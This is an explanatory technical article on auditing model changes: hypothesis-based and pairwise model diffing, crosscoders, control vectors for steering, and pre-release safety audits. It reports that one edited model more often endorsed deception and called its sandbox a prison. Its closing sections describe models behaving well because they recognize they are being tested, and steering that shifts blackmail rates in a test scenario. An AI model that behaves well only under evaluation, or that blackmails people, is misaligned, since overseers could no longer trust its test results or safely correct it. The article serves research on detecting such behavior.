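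2. For each group, show a strong model (GPT-5) 20 answers from each of the two models and ask it to describe how they differ. The description is the hypothesis.
3. Give a judge model the hypothesis and one new answer with its prompt, without saying which model wrote the answer. The judge rates from 0 to 100 how well it fits the description of the original model.
4. Repeat this for 120 to 400 answers to prompts that GPT-5 has not seen. Keep the hypothesis only if the ratings separate the two models well enough to pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5%.
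5. Have GPT-5 summarize the themes that recur in the surviving hypotheses.

They measure the separation with the *AUC*, the probability that a random answer from the original model gets a higher rating than a random answer from the changed one. An AUC of 0.5 means the judge does no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means every answer from the original model is rated higher than every answer from the changed one.

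The prompts came from three existing datasets. Persona contains questions about whether the model would make certain statements about values and personality, TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions, and BOLD contains openings of Wikipedia sentences for the model to finish. Pope and colleagues compared three changed models with their originals: Llama 3.1 8B after training on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3 8B after ten ROME edits, and Llama 2 7B after training to forget Harry Potter. The table gives the number of hypotheses that passed, averaged over three runs.

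| Intervention | Persona (135 hypotheses) | TruthfulQA (15) | BOLD (50) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 12.7 | 25.3 |
| Ten ROME edits | 41 | 12.7 | 37.3 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 0.7 | 10 |

### What ten edits changed

The ten edits concerned unrelated facts, such as a date of death and the year a missile entered service. One changed the theater director Abel Seyler's last home to Tirana, Albania, and another placed a man named Mohammad Naseem in Tajikistan. Accuracy on the edited facts, the usual measure of success, rose from 36% to 98%. Accuracy on questions that depend on those facts rose only from 57% to 59%, and the score for leaving neighboring facts unchanged was 80%.

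Those tests could not have revealed the main side effect. The edited model often changed the subject to politics and human rights in Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union. When it completed sentences about film and television actors, it described them as exiles, political prisoners or victims of assassination. The judge distinguished the two models well in this group, with an AUC of 0.88.

The edited model also tended to treat statements about personality as items in a psychological test, responding with rating scales and diagnoses. Pope and colleagues suspect it learned this from the question format of the edits. They also report that the model more often endorsed dominance, deception and the pursuit of maximum impact.

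A conventional yes-or-no test showed almost none of this. Across the 135 Persona categories, the probability that the model agreed with a statement changed by only about 1.5 percentage points on average. A model can agree with a statement as often as before but explain its answer very differently. For example, the model's agreement with statements about escaping from a sandbox (a restricted test environment) fell by about one percentage point, but it more often described the sandbox as a prison.

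The evidence is weaker for the ethical changes than for the political drift. Pope and colleagues' examples have AUCs of only about 0.58 to 0.61. Each hypothesis also combines several differences, so a judge that recognizes one difference can validate the whole description, including parts that are wrong. Pope and colleagues do not run a separate statistical test on the final summaries of themes.

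The content of the edits plausibly explains the drift toward Albania, but nobody has tested this directly. Researchers could repeat the experiment with ten edits about another subject, such as Brazilian football, and see whether the drift changes to match. Random weight changes of the same size would show how much of the damage comes from disturbing the weights at all.

Making the model forget Harry Potter had milder effects. The changed model more often left sentences about real people and institutions unfinished, filled them with generic text or got the facts wrong. None of the hypotheses that passed mentioned Harry Potter, so the search found damage related to the target without any prompts about Harry Potter. The largest AUC was 0.64.

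### How small a change the search can find

The absence of any validated difference on the Persona prompts is encouraging, but it rules out only fairly large changes. According to Pope and colleagues, the smallest AUC that can pass is roughly

0.5 + z/√(3N)

where N is the number of answers the judge rates and z depends on the significance threshold. For the Harry Potter model, N was 400. The first discovery among 135 hypotheses requires a z of about 3.4, so its AUC has to reach about 0.6.

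Suppose a behavior appears in a fraction f of the changed model's answers and never in the original's. If the judge always recognizes it and otherwise gives random ratings, the AUC is 0.5 + f/2. The behavior would have to appear in about 20% of answers for the AUC to reach 0.6. At 5%, the AUC would be 0.525, and the search would almost certainly miss it. GPT-5 might also fail to suggest the right hypothesis, because a behavior that appears in 1% of answers is absent from a sample of 20 answers about 82% of the time.

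The search therefore detects changes in typical answers, and Pope and colleagues warn that it may miss rare or adversarial failures. They tested it by instructing a model to take on one of 36 personas, such as a Hindu or a narcissist. In every run, at least one hypothesis identified the persona, but an instructed persona is usually a much stronger change than a side effect. On average, 65% of the prompt groups revealed the persona, but only 10% did so for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model seldom expressed even when told to.

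The number of hypotheses that pass also depends on the judge. For the edited model, about 29 hypotheses per prompt set passed with the main judge, compared with 14 and 17 with two other judges. With all three judges, the most differences appeared after training on reasoning and the fewest after unlearning, so this ordering is more reliable than any single count.

Writing and judging a hypothesis costs about 9 cents in model fees, or roughly $20 for the 200 hypotheses about the edited model. These figures exclude the computing needed to generate the 16,000 to 82,000 answers for each comparison. At these prices a developer could easily run the search after every batch of edits, though Pope and colleagues consider it too expensive for continuous monitoring.

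### Comparing answers in pairs

Comparing two models' answers directly can catch less frequent changes. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) show a judge both models' answers to the same prompt. The judge picks the answer that better fits the hypothesis, or neither. One of their models had learned to give risky financial advice. The hypothesis that it gave harmful advice applied to only 17 of 500 new prompts (3.4%), but the judge picked the right model all 17 times. Guessing would produce that result about once in 130,000 attempts. With the ratings of single answers that Pope and colleagues use, the same behavior would give an AUC of about 0.52, too low to pass.

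Kempf and colleagues compared two ways of generating hypotheses from 1,000 real conversations with chatbots. In the first, a language model describes differences between pairs of answers, and a program groups similar descriptions. The second, adapted from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), passes the answers through a third model with an SAE and looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers. The methods were about equally accurate, but the SAE method tended to describe details. When a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, the language-model method found more tables, while the SAE method found more vertical bars and hyphens. Only the language-model method detected that the model trained on financial advice wrote much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

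Both methods failed on a Gemma model that had learned to assume that its user is female. They detected a side effect of the training, shorter and less detailed answers, but missed the assumption itself because the model almost never expressed it in the answers they compared. Kempf and colleagues conclude that these methods are not yet ready for use as a safety audit on their own. The researchers' scores also cover only the differences that a method reports, so they don't measure how many it misses.

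### Comparing internal states

A developer with access to the model's internals can look for changes that have not yet appeared in its answers. Researchers call comparisons between models *model diffing*, and often use a *crosscoder* for those that involve internal states. This is a variant of the SAE that learns one set of features for two models at once:

ĥ_A = b_A + Σ z_k a_k, ĥ_B = b_B + Σ z_k b_k

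The two models share the activation z_k, but the feature has a separate direction in each, a_k in model A and b_k in model B. If a_k is close to zero and b_k is long, the feature is probably new in model B. If both are long, the models share the feature.

Comparing a new model with an earlier one lets developers concentrate on what changed instead of analyzing each new model from the beginning. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) suggests that such a comparison might have revealed the excessive flattery in an update of OpenAI's GPT-4o before its release in April 2025, but this is speculation because nobody ran the test.

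Small interventions are harder to detect this way. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to find the subtle shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes within one architecture, and proposes a version designed to find them. But *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that just subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's can reveal what the training was about. If edits leave similar traces, the drift toward Albania might have been visible in the activations on ordinary text, which would be easy to test on the edited Llama model.

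It can also be hard to tell where a new feature comes from. If researchers train one SAE on the original model and another on the changed model with new data, a feature that appears only in the second may come from the data rather than the change to the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a remedy that adapts the first SAE to the new data alone, then to the new model alone, and finally to both. Features that appear only with both probably result from the model's training. For steering and editing, a developer can avoid the problem by running both versions of the model on the same text with the same SAE, as Duan did when counting disturbed features.

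Internal comparisons still have the faults of SAEs, including features that mix concepts and results that vary between training runs. A change in a feature also may not affect behavior, since later layers may not use the change or may cancel it. A developer would therefore use the comparison, like forecasts made before steering, to decide which behaviors to test.

### Control interventions

Even a confirmed change in behavior may have little to do with the concept a steering vector represents. Almost any large enough change to a model's activations can alter its behavior, so researchers compare the vector with control directions, which each rule out different explanations.

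| Control | What it has in common with the vector | What an equally large effect would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norm-matched random direction | Length | Any push of this size changes the behavior |
| Off-target-matched random direction | Disturbance of unrelated text | General disruption changes the behavior |
| Vector for an unrelated contrast | Method of construction | Many vectors built this way change the behavior |

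A random vector of the same length as the steering vector is usually too easy a comparison, because it lies mostly along directions that the model hardly uses. Ong and colleagues found that even much longer random vectors had almost no effect. Off-target matching therefore increases the random vector's length until it shifts the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector does. Raj and *SteerCheck* both used this kind of control.

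One control is not enough, because controls differ from one another. Even if the steering vector were no different from 19 control vectors, it would have the largest effect by chance one time in 20. Reaching the 1% level takes 99 controls. The average of the controls can also be misleading. If half of them raise the rate of a harmful behavior by 20 percentage points and half lower it by 20, their average effect is zero, even though a 20-point effect from the steering vector would not be unusual.

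### Steering in pre-release audits

These controls have become important because laboratories now steer models to check whether their safety tests can be trusted. A model may behave well in a test only because it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on this *evaluation awareness*, and *Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that Anthropic's researchers found that it increased during training.

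Auditors can measure how much a model's behavior depends on evaluation awareness, its recognition that it is being tested. They build a vector from the contrast between texts about a test and texts about real use, then use it to steer the model away from recognizing a test. If the model then behaves worse, its good behavior may have depended on that recognition. But if the vector also has the collateral effect of making the model more reckless for unrelated reasons, the auditors will overestimate the role of evaluation awareness.

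The UK AI Security Institute repeated this kind of experiment on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a scenario where the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone. *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news report by Smith, reports that some vectors with no connection to safety changed the rate of blackmail about as much as those designed to suppress evaluation awareness. One of these unrelated vectors came from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf. Steering toward the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering toward the top shelf prevented it and often made the model say that it was in a test.

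Reversing the vector reversed the effect, so general disruption can't easily explain it. But the vector came from a single pair of sentences, so it may contain accidental differences between them. The model's behavior in this scenario may also be so finely balanced that many different vectors can change it. The team monitored mathematics and tool use to check that steering had not badly damaged the model, but such checks don't show whether a vector acts only on evaluation awareness.

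The report says the team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real gaming of tests, but wants more work before anyone relies on them. Its early results suggest that changing what the model thinks a test is for may work at least as well as hiding the test. Evaluation awareness remains a problem for auditors. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model showed significant rates of it and did not always express it in words.
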